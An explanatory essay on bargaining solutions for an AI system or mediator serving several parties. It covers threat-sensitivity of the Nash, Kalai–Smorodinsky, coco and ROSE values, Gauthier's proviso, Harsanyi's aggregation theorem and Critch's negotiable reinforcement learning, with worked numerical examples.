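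Matthew could still refuse in the hope of getting more by haggling with Luke directly. His success would depend on whether he can commit himself, how long he can bear the noise, and whether he cares about his reputation in later disputes. If he could get 93 per cent of the evenings that way, he would turn down a mediator that offered him 55 per cent. A mediator whose authority depends on consent therefore needs to estimate what each party could get without its help, which can be very different from what that party would get if no agreement were reached.

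A mediator that the parties cannot easily bypass has more freedom to ignore threats. Two people who share one AI system, for example, may have no other way to settle how it behaves. If its rule does not respond to threats, they gain nothing by threatening each other and can spend their effort on something else.

### Gauthier's cleared starting point

David Gauthier wanted to keep bargaining as the basis of morality without rewarding coercion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that rational people would agree to moral constraints because everyone gains from them, and that they would also have reason to keep to the agreement. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the second claim sets him apart from Rawls and Harsanyi, who use the idea of an agreement only to work out what morality requires.

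Gauthier's bargaining rule makes the smallest of the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions as large as possible, so with two parties it selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people join or leave the group, the rule never makes one remaining member better off and another worse off, whereas the Nash solution can. This matters when a whole society is bargaining. But if a subgroup applied the Nash solution again to its own combined share, the division of that share would not change, and Gauthier's rule lacks this kind of stability.

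The rule alone would not satisfy Rawls, because it gives Matthew his 64 per cent when the din is the disagreement point. Gauthier therefore restricts where bargaining may start. He adapts a condition from John Locke, which he calls the proviso. It forbids people to better their own position through dealings that leave someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. Before bargaining begins, each party has to give up whatever it gained by violating the proviso. This rules out party 1's threat of (−1, −4), because party 2 would lose 4 units only through party 1's action. The disagreement point returns to (0, 0), and the parties get 5 each.

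Gauthier bases his argument for the proviso more on rationality than on sympathy for the victim. He imagines slave-owners who offer to stop using force if their slaves agree to keep serving them. Both sides would gain, because the owners would no longer spend resources on force and the slaves would no longer suffer it. But only the force made the bargain attractive to the slaves, so once it stops they have no reason to keep their side, and the agreement would need renewed coercion to last. Even a powerful party therefore has a reason to accept the proviso if it wants an agreement that others will keep willingly. A party that can keep using force with few resources may not care.

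Gauthier excludes fewer advantages from the starting point than Rawls does. Someone with rare talents may still bargain from what they could earn with them alone, and the proviso does not help the worker in the wage example if the employer did nothing to cause the worker's poverty. The proviso answers the objection to threats but not most of Sen's objection.

Gauthier's proviso also takes judgement to apply. Neither neighbour would play over the other for pleasure, so playing at the same time looks like coercion, and the proviso seems to rule it out as the disagreement point. If we use silence instead, Matthew's share under Kalai–Smorodinsky falls from 64 to 56 per cent, and if we use the security levels, it falls to 55 per cent. But if we apply Gauthier's test literally, the baseline is how each man would fare in the other's absence. Each would play in peace every evening, so both would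 start with a utility of 1, which no division of the evenings can give them both.

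## Proposals to make the outcome depend less on threats

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can both reward threats, which gives parties a reason to put resources into making them before mediation begins. Several proposals are meant to weaken this incentive by changing how the parties divide their gains or by restricting what can serve as a disagreement point.

### What arming costs under different rules

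Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compare bargaining rules by how much the parties waste on weapons. In their model, two agents claim the same land, and each divides its labour between producing goods and making guns. They choose their guns first and cannot sign a contract to limit them. Then they either fight or divide the land by a rule that both knew in advance. If they fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and each agent's chance of winning depends on both agents' guns. Extra land is worth less to an agent that already has plenty, so both prefer a suitable division to the gamble of fighting. The model also applies to lawsuits, where the parties spend on legal fees instead of guns.

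The disagreement point is the utility each agent expects from a fight. Guns raise an agent's disagreement utility and lower its rival's, but they also shrink the feasible set, because labour spent on guns is not available for production.

Anbarci and colleagues compare the egalitarian solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the equal-sacrifice solution, under which both agents fall short of their ideal utilities by the same amount. If the agents are identical, each gets half the land under all three rules, so the rules differ only in how much the agents waste on guns. They make the most guns under the egalitarian solution, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Both agents are therefore best off under equal sacrifice.

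The ranking comes from how strongly each rule responds to the disagreement point. Under the egalitarian solution, an extra gun directly improves its owner's claim, while the labour spent on it reduces a surplus that both agents share. Under equal sacrifice, the disagreement point matters only because it limits how much each agent could ask for. An extra gun leaves its owner less labour to work the land, which lowers the owner's ideal utility, and it helps the owner only by reducing what the rival could ask for. The incentive to arm under Kalai–Smorodinsky is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules.

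In a simple example, each agent has one unit of labour and no land of its own, and one unit of land is in dispute. Output is the square root of the product of land and labour, and an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the guns. The agents spend 45 per cent of their labour on guns under the egalitarian solution, 35 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 27 per cent under equal sacrifice. Compared with a world without guns, output falls by 26, 19 and 14 per cent respectively.

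Anbarci and colleagues left out the Nash solution because it is hard to compare with the others algebraically, but in their simulations it most resembled Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the numerical example the two are almost the same, at 35.4 and 35.0 per cent. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* later extended the model to include the Nash solution and let the agents trade. In the extended model, the Nash solution always leads to some arming, but when the gains from trade are large, at least one of the egalitarian and equal-sacrifice solutions can support peace with no guns.

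The case for equal sacrifice is weaker when the agents differ. Anbarci and colleagues could not rank the rules in general for unequal agents. In their numerical work, equal sacrifice kept its advantage unless the agents differed substantially, in which case there was sometimes no rule that both preferred. Equal sacrifice also requires utilities to be comparable between agents, because it equates one agent's loss with another's.

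Equal sacrifice is not always immune to threats either. In the earlier example of dividing 10 units, a threat of (−1, −4) does not change the equal-sacrifice outcome, because each party's best agreement is still worth 10. But if the parties can also pay each other from their own resources, the threat raises party 1's ideal utility more than party 2's, and equal sacrifice gives them 6.5 and 3.5, as the Nash solution does.

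### The coco value

Payments between the parties also make the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions less important. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out that earlier threat games built on the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give the same answer when two parties can pay each other freely and value money in proportion to its amount. Kalai and Kalai call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and give a direct formula for it.

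Their example has two hot-dog sellers who each choose between the airport, with 40 customers a day, and the beach, with 100. Seller 1 makes $1 on each hot dog and seller 2 makes $2. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. The method divides every pair of profits into a shared part, which is the average of the two, and a zero-sum part, which is the amount by which each seller's profit is above or below that average.

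| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Profits | Shared part, for each | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 20 and 40 | 30 | −10 and +10 |
| Airport | Beach | 40 and 200 | 120 | −80 and +80 |
| Beach | Airport | 100 and 80 | 90 | +10 and −10 |
| Beach | Beach | 50 and 100 | 75 | −25 and +25 |

In the shared part the sellers want the same thing, so they take the maximum of 120 each. In the zero-sum part each wants to get as far ahead of the other as possible. Both go to the beach, because neither can do better against an opponent with the opposite aim, and this gives the minimax value of −25 for seller 1 and +25 for seller 2. Adding the two parts gives a coco value of 95 for seller 1 and 145 for seller 2. The sellers get these payoffs when seller 1 goes to the airport and seller 2 goes to the beach and pays seller 1 $55.

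Suppose seller 1 could instead spend the day sabotaging seller 2's business. Seller 1 would earn nothing, and seller 2 would lose $200 wherever it went. The best plan is still worth $240 in total, but sabotage would put seller 1 ahead by $100 in the zero-sum part. The coco value becomes $220 for seller 1 and $20 for seller 2, so seller 1 gains $125 a day from sabotage it never carries out.

The coco value does filter out threats that would hurt the party making them at least as much as their target, as in the division of 10 units. In another example from Kalai and Kalai, one player chooses between payoffs of (2, 2) and (2, 0). This player can hurt the other without lowering its own payoff, and the coco value is (3, 1). If carrying out the threat would hurt the player making it more than the other player, the coco value stays at (2, 2).

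Kalai and Kalai prove that only the coco value satisfies a short list of axioms. For games without private information, these are:

- The parties achieve the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its share.
- A party that does better than the other in every outcome does not end up with less.
- A new option that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
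- A party never loses by gaining an option.

A rule that doesn't pay for threats therefore has to give up at least one of these.

### Kinder fallback points

Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, gives up the last one. The post, by a pseudonymous writer, is part of a series on bargaining on the forum LessWrong. It first describes the coco value in another way. Each party names a fallback strategy to follow if the talks fail. The two strategies together produce a disagreement point, from which the parties move to the largest total and split the increase equally. A party that expects this split does best by naming the strategy that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. For the hot-dog sellers, both name going to the beach, which gives them 50 and 100. The best plan adds 90 to the total, so each gains 45, and the result is again 95 and 145.

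In this form, the coco value is Nash's threat game with payments, and it has the same weakness. If the talks failed, seller 1 would regret naming sabotage as its threat.

Diffractor traces the problem to a step in the uniqueness proof. If seller 1 could do nothing except sabotage, seller 2 would sensibly pay a lot to avoid it. By the proof's reasoning, a party never loses by gaining an option, so seller 1 must get at least as much when it can also sell hot dogs. Diffractor accepts the first half of this argument but rejects the second, because paying someone whose only option is harmful, through no fault of their own, doesn't commit anyone to paying a person who has other options.

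The proposed replacement keeps the equal split but requires the disagreement point to be an equilibrium, so that each party's fallback is its best reply to the other's. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which each party receives a recommended move through a shared random signal and neither gains by ignoring its recommendation. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

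In the sabotage example, seller 1 earns more at the beach than from sabotage, whatever seller 2 does, so sabotage can't be part of any equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both sellers at the beach, and the outcome stays at 95 and 145 with or without the threat.

Many games have several equilibria, however, and Diffractor offers no principled way to choose between them. Kalai and Kalai describe two neighbours with a shared lawn that either can water. If one waters, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both water or neither does, both get 0. In one equilibrium the first neighbour always waters, and in another the second always does. Both are efficient, so there is no further gain to divide. The first neighbour can end up with anything from 1 to 5, depending on which equilibrium the mediator picks. The mediator could choose a fair coin toss between the two, but that would rely on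 an idea of fairness that the proposal does not contain. Diffractor also leaves open how to extend the method to more than two parties, since what a coalition can earn depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves.

The lawn example also shows why Kalai and Kalai wanted the axiom that Diffractor drops. The coco value gives each neighbour 3, even if the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks, in which case the first neighbour waters and the second pays. With an equilibrium as the disagreement point, the first neighbour would water anyway, so the second is guaranteed 5 if their sprinkler is broken. Each neighbour then has a reason to break their own sprinkler before the other does. A mediator that uses this disagreement point to avoid rewarding threats may therefore reward people for making themselves less able to act.

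### The ROSE value

In a later post in the series, from September 2022, Diffractor replaced the choice of equilibrium with a definite formula. The name, ROSE, stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It too assumes that the parties can pay each other. With two parties, it imagines that one of them moves first and commits itself to an action. The other will reply with whatever is best for itself, unless the first mover pays it to do something else. The first mover pays just enough to get the reply with the largest total and keeps the rest. If party 1 moves first, this leaves it with

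S₁ = max over a [ max over b (u₁ + u₂) − max over b (u₂) ],

where a is party 1's action, b is party 2's reply, and both may randomise. The two then switch to the best plan overall, and party 2 keeps whatever is left after party 1 has received S₁. The ROSE value is the average over the two possible orders. If T is the largest total the parties can reach, party 1 gets

T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

Suppose seller 1 moves first and commits to the beach. Without a payment, seller 2 would go there too and earn 100. If seller 2 goes to the airport instead, the two earn 180 in total, so seller 1 can bring seller 2's income up to 100 and keep 80. If seller 2 moves first, it also commits to the beach, and seller 1 could earn at most 50 without a payment. The highest total is then 240, so seller 2 can ensure seller 1 gets 50 and keep 190. Averaged over the two orders, seller 1 gets 65 and seller 2 gets 145.

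Sabotage doesn't change these numbers. It lowers the total and seller 2's best reply by the same amount, so the difference, which is what seller 1 can keep, doesn't grow. More generally, Diffractor proves that for any number of parties, giving everyone a button that destroys other people's utility, in addition to their normal moves, leaves the ROSE value unchanged however powerful the buttons are. Diffractor also proves that the parties reach the largest total, that small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in shares, and that nobody gets less than they could guarantee themselves alone.

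An earlier extension to three or more parties lacked that last property. It treated each coalition as a single player, and a party could do worse by taking part than by leaving. The final version puts all the parties in a random order instead.

A stronger theorem covers the special case where only one party can act and the other can only pay. In that case, ROSE is the only rule that is unaffected by the destructive buttons and meets four other conditions: it reaches the largest total, gives nobody less than they can guarantee themselves, is unaffected by duplicate options, and never leaves the acting party worse off for gaining an option. ROSE gives the acting party exactly what it could get without being paid, and the other party gets the rest.

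ROSE can be harsh on sellers. Suppose a baker has a loaf that is worth $5 to a customer, and there are no other buyers. The baker can hand it over or throw it away. The coco value gives each of them $2.50, but ROSE gives the customer the whole $5. Throwing the loaf away earns the baker nothing, so ROSE treats a refusal to sell as a threat and protects the customer from it. A baker who expects this won't bake unless the customer agrees to a price beforehand.

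ROSE also resists only some threats, and a threat to do harm only if the other side acts a certain way can still work. Suppose seller 1 can sell at the beach and wreck seller 2's stand only if seller 2 comes there too, leaving seller 2 with a loss of $200. If seller 1 moves first, seller 2's best reply is the airport, which it will choose without being paid, so seller 1 keeps 100 instead of 80. Seller 1's ROSE value rises from 65 to 75. Making the damage ten times worse would not raise it further, because the threat already keeps seller 2 away. Diffractor considers ROSE a large improvement on the coco value but not a solution, and suggests that if both sides perfected such threats, the result would be close to tossing a coin for who gets their favourite outcome.

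Diffractor has a proof that singles out ROSE when two parties can both act, but considers it unsatisfying because some of its axioms are far from obvious. Diffractor also leaves open how to extend ROSE to parties with private information. If the parties cannot pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes to choose from.

### Telling a threat from an outside option

All these proposals need some way to distinguish a threat from a legitimate outside option. A natural test is what the party would do for its own sake if the talks had already failed. It might still sell to another buyer, for example, but it would not smash a rival's stand if it gained nothing by doing so. The coco value does not make this distinction. Kalai and Kalai describe a manufacturer that can sell through a distributor or directly to an outside buyer. Once the outside price is above the cost of production, each dollar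 added to that price moves 50 cents from the distributor to the manufacturer, until the distributor has nothing left to offer. If a party becomes able to do the other an extra dollar of harm at no cost to itself, that also moves 50 cents to it from the other.

Kinder fallback points build the test into the disagreement point, but a party can evade it. Suppose a rival company offers seller 1 a fee of $60 for sabotaging seller 2. Seller 1 would earn only $50 with both sellers at the beach, so sabotage is now its best fallback and becomes part of the equilibrium. The table shows how much of the $240 total seller 1 receives with this option and the earlier ones.

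| Seller 1's extra option | Coco | Kinder fallback | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $95 | $95 | $65 |
| Sabotage for nothing | $220 | $95 | $65 |
| Sabotage only if seller 2 comes to the beach | $130 | $95 to $130 | $75 |
| Sabotage for a $60 fee | $250 | $250 | $70 |

The fee costs the rival nothing if the sellers agree, and it raises seller 1's share under the kinder fallback from $95 to $250, which is more than the whole day's profit. A reader commenting on Diffractor's post made the general point that parties would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. ROSE does much better here, paying seller 1 half of the $10 improvement in its own fallback and nothing for the $200 of damage.

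The conditional threat passes the equilibrium test for a different reason. If seller 2 stays at the airport, seller 1 never has to carry out the threat, so it loses nothing by making it. The test applies only to what the parties actually do in the fallback, and that never includes carrying out a successful threat.

Even with complete information about payoffs, the test can give results that many people would reject. Workers on strike give up wages to put pressure on an employer, so strikes often fail the test, yet many countries protect them by law. With the lawn, the answer depends on ownership. Kalai and Kalai think an equal split is fair if the neighbours own the lawn together. If one owns it and the other merely enjoys the view, they find it more reasonable for the owner to water it without being paid. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a mediator given only the payoffs can't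 distinguish them. It has the same difficulty with Gauthier's starting point, which depends on who has wronged whom.

The mediator also has to know what would happen if the talks failed, which it never observes when they succeed. A comment on Diffractor's post suggests accepting that some negotiations will fail and basing the disagreement point on what happens in those cases. This would replace the parties' claims with evidence, but a party that knew about the method could carry out a few threats to influence that evidence.

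### Who would accept such a rule

A party that loses from a change of rule may still do better with the mediator than without it. Seller 1's share falls from $220 to $95 when the mediator replaces the coco value with a milder fallback, but seller 1 can expect only $50 if it walks out. A milder fallback leaves nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement, if in that case the parties would play the equilibrium that the mediator uses as the fallback.

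The coco value can give a party less than it would get by leaving. With one sprinkler broken, the neighbour who can't water gets 3, but could get 5 by leaving if the other would water anyway. ROSE guarantees each party only what it could secure against the worst behaviour of the others, which may be less than it expects to get in practice. Kalai and Kalai note that voluntary arbitration can settle into either everyone taking part or everyone refusing and playing the original game.

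Before either has bought weapons, two similar parties would both choose equal sacrifice over the egalitarian solution, because each expects to spend less on weapons under that rule. Once one of them is heavily armed, it has a reason to insist on a rule that takes its weapons into account. A mediator that announces its rule early can therefore prevent some of this spending, provided the parties believe it will keep to the rule and expect to use it. If they expect to fight anyway, weapons remain useful under any rule.

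### Making failed threats less harmful

Another remedy reduces the damage when bargaining fails, without changing the division. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed it under the name "safe Pareto improvements", for people who send representatives, possibly AI systems, to bargain for them. The people change their representatives' instructions so that, however the bargaining would have gone under the old instructions, everyone does at least as well.

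The sellers could apply this to sabotage. Seller 2 tells its representative to treat a threat against a worthless token as it would treat a threat of sabotage, and seller 1 tells its representative to threaten only the token. If the talks fail, seller 1 destroys the token, and both sellers go to the beach as usual. Suppose talks under the coco value fail one day in ten. If the threat is real sabotage, seller 1 makes an average of $198 a day and seller 2 loses an average of $2. If the threat is against the token, seller 1 makes an average of $203 a day and seller 2 makes $28.

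Both sellers gain without having to agree on what division is fair, so the change is easier to accept than a new bargaining rule. It works only if the representatives bargain over the token just as they would have bargained over the real threat. If seller 2's representative took the token less seriously, seller 1 would go back to threatening sabotage. Because the threat works as well as before, seller 1 still gets $220 when the talks succeed and has the same reason to acquire the means of sabotage.

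## One machine serving two owners with different beliefs

The utilitarian sum does not reward threats, and a well-known theorem also supports it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a group whose choices meet a few modest conditions must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

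The theorem has three premises. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility. The group, or the machine that acts for it, does so too. And the group respects unanimity: if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, the group ranks it higher. It follows that the group's utility function is

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

with a fixed positive weight for each member.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for the two-person case that needs little mathematics. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and the group's score is 0 when both get their worst and 1 when both get their best. We want to find the group's score for an outcome that gives person 1 a utility of a and person 2 a utility of s.

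Suppose one coin toss gives person 1 a utility of a and person 2 a utility of s on heads, and gives both their worst outcome, with utility 0, on tails. A second toss gives person 1 a utility of a on heads and person 2 a utility of s on tails, while the other person gets the worst outcome. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so both people are indifferent between them, and by unanimity the group is too. Because the group ranks gambles by expected utility, and its score for (0, 0) is set to 0, its score for (a, s) must equal its score for (a, 0) plus its score for (0, s). When only one person's outcome varies, the group has to follow that person's ranking of gambles, so these two scores are a and s multiplied by constants, which are the weights.

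*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but that later authors gave sound ones. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, showed that the result is robust, because a group that violates unanimity only slightly must still be close to a weighted sum.

The Nash solution satisfies unanimity, so it must violate the premise about how the group ranks gambles. Suppose two people want the same indivisible prize, and each gains 1 from having it. The product of gains is 0 whoever gets it. A coin toss gives each an expected gain of 0.5 and a product of 0.25, so the Nash solution ranks the toss above both of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. Many people would agree with this ranking, because a coin toss seems fairer than handing the prize to one person. But once the coin has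 landed, a machine that applied the rule afresh would toss it again, so it has to commit to the result of the first toss.

### Why a losing party might accept a sum

The theorem does not fix the weights, so a machine that gives one owner a million times the weight of the other still satisfies every premise. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want to maximise average utility. But the owners of a machine know who they are, and an owner who expects to lose under equal weights can refuse to share it.

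The owners have a better reason to agree to maximising the sum of their payoffs if the machine will settle many disputes. Suppose it will settle a thousand small ones, each worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, and each owner has more at stake in half of them. If the machine maximises the sum, it always decides for the owner with 3 at stake, so each owner loses five hundred disputes but averages 1.5 per dispute. If it tossed a coin every time, each would average only 1.

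This argument works only when the stakes balance out. If the same owner had 3 at stake every time, the other would lose every dispute and would prefer the coin. Applied to the whole series, the Nash solution gives each owner 1.5 per dispute when the stakes balance and half of the disputes when they don't. So repetition justifies maximizing the sum to both owners only when bargaining over the whole series would lead to the same policy.

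Another question is what the machine is adding up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection to Harsanyi. According to this objection, if utilities only represent choices, the theorem shows that the group maximises a sum but not that the sum is worth maximising.

### When the owners disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible results of each choice. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch dropped this assumption and found that a machine with fixed weights may then follow a policy that both owners would agree to replace. He extended the result with Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), and with Nishant Desai and Russell in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

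In Critch's model, two principals choose a policy for a machine that will act over several steps and make an observation at each. Each principal has its own utility function and beliefs about how the world behaves and what the machine will observe. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Pareto optimality depends on the utility each principal expects from a policy before the machine acts, given its own beliefs.

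The theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂].

Here P₁ is the probability, under principal 1's beliefs, of what the machine has observed given the actions it took, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the action and the rest of the policy. The machine therefore evaluates each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs and multiplies that principal's weight by how well those beliefs predicted the observations.

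The proof uses the fact that the machine can randomise between policies, which makes the feasible set of expected utilities convex. Every efficient policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two principals' initial expected utilities. Each principal's initial expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by the probabilities that principal assigns to them. The machine can plan for each observation separately, weighting each principal's utility by their initial weight times the probability they assigned to that observation. If the principals have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

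### A bet over a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

Suppose first that each person's utility is proportional to the amount of cake they get. The starting weights are equal. If the cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the weights become 9 to 1 and Alice gets the whole cake. If it looks green, Bob gets it. Alice and Bob have in effect bet on the color, and each is 90% confident of winning. Beforehand, each therefore expects 0.9 of a cake, compared with 0.5 if the robot always splits it evenly.

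In Critch's own version, a whole cake is worth 30 to either person and half a cake is worth 20. The bet is then worth 27 to each beforehand, again 0.9 of the maximum, while an even split is worth 20, or 0.67 of it. He needs these utilities to prove that fixed weights can't reproduce the bet. When utility is proportional to cake, every division gets the same score under equal weights, so a robot with fixed weights could carry out the bet by how it breaks ties. When half a cake is worth 20, such a robot splits the cake whenever Alice's share of the total weight is between a third and two thirds, whatever the colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time. At either boundary, it can split the cake or give it all to the favoured person, but the other person still expects no more than 20.

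The robot doesn't bet on every disagreement. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure, the colour would move the weights only to 6 to 4, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer this, because a bet would be worth only 18 to each.

### Choosing the starting weights by bargaining

With Critch's utilities and the original 90 per cent beliefs, the robot has five efficient policies, apart from mixtures of neighbouring ones.

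| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Starting weights, Alice to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | Above 18 to 1 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 | 9 to 2, up to 18 to 1 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 2 to 9, up to 9 to 2 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 1 to 18, up to 2 to 9 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | Below 1 to 18 |

Critch's theorem does not rank the rows, and he notes that serving one player and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal. A bargaining solution can choose between the rows once we know the disagreement point. If nobody gets any cake without an agreement, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select the bet worth 27 to each player.

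Suppose instead that Alice has another offer, worth 28 to her, if the talks fail. She would turn down the bet. The Nash solution now gives her the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green, so she expects 29 and Bob expects 18. Starting weights of 9 to 1 produce this policy. If the cake is green, the weights become equal and the robot splits the cake in half.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 29.2 and Bob 13.8, but here the weights alone do not specify the policy. They must start at 18 to 1, so that a green cake changes them to 2 to 1. At that ratio, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, and the robot must give it all to Alice 23 per cent of the time. Critch lists this as an open problem, because a bargain specifies a pair of expected utilities, while the weights may identify only the straight segment of the frontier that contains it. He suggests altering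 the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves.

Critch also leaves open whether principals would report their beliefs and outside options honestly. A principal can sometimes gain by lying about its beliefs, although one of the NeurIPS reviews of the 2018 paper suggests that the rule discourages cheating because a principal gains weight by supplying a model that predicts well. In the cake example, suppose nobody gets cake without an agreement, and Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. The Nash solution then gives her the whole cake if it is red, and a 75 per cent chance of half if it is green. By her true beliefs this is worth 28.5, compared with 27 if she is honest, and Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 20.25. The lie reduces her weight if the cake is red, but she still has enough to get all of it, and the weight she gains if it is green gives her the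 chance of half.

### The algorithm and the frozen lake

To compute a policy, Desai and colleagues imagine a hidden coin, tossed once at the start, that determines both how the world works and whose utility counts. If it lands heads, the world behaves as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility matters. If it lands tails, the same is true for principal 2. The chances of heads and tails are the starting weights. As the machine makes observations, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how the coin landed, and that estimate gives the new weights. This turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a single agent that acts without seeing everything relevant, so existing planning methods can solve it.

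They tried this on FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent moves towards a goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach a different goal and believed the ice was slippery, so each move would fail with probability 0.2. They computed a policy with point-based value iteration, which works out good plans for a sample of the agent's possible beliefs, in this case 331.

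When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal. Each successful move multiplied the odds in principal 1's favour by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes in a row, the odds had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards principal 1's goal. On slippery ice, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover. If it had allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure, its odds would have fallen by a factor of 20.

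Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how the losing principal would judge its prospects at that point. Principal 2's estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Principal 1's estimate collapsed after the first slip.

The experiment shows that the method can settle a bet in a small grid world, though the agent could see its position and had both principals' models from the start. One reviewer objected to calling the method reinforcement learning, since the agent plans from known models and doesn't learn from rewards.

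### After the bet is settled

The loser of a bet has a reason to reopen the agreement. If the cake is green, Alice gets nothing and would rather split it. Bob has no reason to agree, unless Alice can switch the robot off or go to court. If either of them can force an even split after seeing the colour, the bet is worthless and they are back to 20 each. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the gains depend on the principals upholding the contract after its bets are settled. They leave for future work the case in which the principals keep some control over the machine.

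The stakes can also grow over time. Suppose one owner believes that a sensor will read red 60 per cent of the time, the other believes 40 per cent, and their predictions don't change as the readings come in. If 60 of the first 100 readings are red, the owners' weights, which started equal, shift to more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the first owner. The machine then serves almost only that owner, although the two disagreed only mildly about a frequency. If the owners are countries, the machine sets aside the interests of the second country's people because their government misjudged a statistic.

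A contract could limit this by guaranteeing each principal a minimum, whatever the machine observes. The principals would then give up some of the gains they expect from betting, but they might accept that loss. One reviewer of the 2018 paper doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality and thought they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

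A deeper objection is that Alice and Bob's agreement may not deserve much respect. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) criticises the Pareto principle for treating agreement for conflicting reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity, the same as agreement for shared reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

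The cake bet fits this description. Alice and Bob each prefer it only because each thinks the other is wrong. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. No single probability of red would make both want to bet, because Alice would need it to be above two thirds and Bob below one third. A mediator with any view of its own about the colour would therefore conclude that the bet is bad for at least one of them.

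Critch's assumptions make the disagreement look more reasonable than it usually is. He supposes that the principals have already learned each other's opinions and decided not to change their own. If Alice and Bob each regarded the other as equally well informed, learning that they disagreed should move both towards 50 per cent confidence in green. At 50 per cent, the bet would be worth 15 to each, and both would prefer to split the cake. Critch recognises that a principal might want to trade some of its weight for information from the other, but his theorem does not cover such trades.

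On the other hand, a mediator that overrules both owners needs better grounds for its beliefs than they have for theirs. If two companies are deciding whether to share a system or build rival ones, the chance to bet on their own forecasts may make sharing attractive, and Critch mainly wants to prevent the races that could follow if they build separately. A designer could compromise by allowing only bets that both parties would accept if they held some common belief. This would rule out the cake bet but still allow trades that benefit both parties because their needs differ.

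The machine can't avoid the issue by adopting a single set of beliefs for the group. Mongin proved in 1995 that when people differ in both beliefs and utilities, a group with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function generally cannot satisfy the Pareto condition. Critch's machine escapes this result because its hidden coin ties the facts to whose interests count. Critch concedes that the coin is a fiction and that many people would consider this mixture of "is" and "ought" confused.

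### The contractualist alternative

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject maximising combined preferences as a goal, even when everyone has the same beliefs. They argue that people often have no complete ranking of their options, that utility theory gives no way to compare one person's gains with another's, and that working out the best policy for a whole society is computationally intractable. They also consider the goal politically infeasible, because every developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has investors, customers and a government whose interests are not impartial.

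Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a contractualist alternative, in which the parties negotiate norms for each kind of AI system, such as traffic rules for self-driving cars, and the system follows those norms while it serves its own users. The norms for a language model could let copyright holders veto the reproduction of their stories, even though most users might enjoy it. Self-interested parties can accept such an arrangement because each benefits from it, and they may find it much easier to agree on a few norms than on a scale for ranking every outcome. If they can't agree, each can often run its own system with little harm to the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this fallback is dangerous when the systems harm outsiders or each other.

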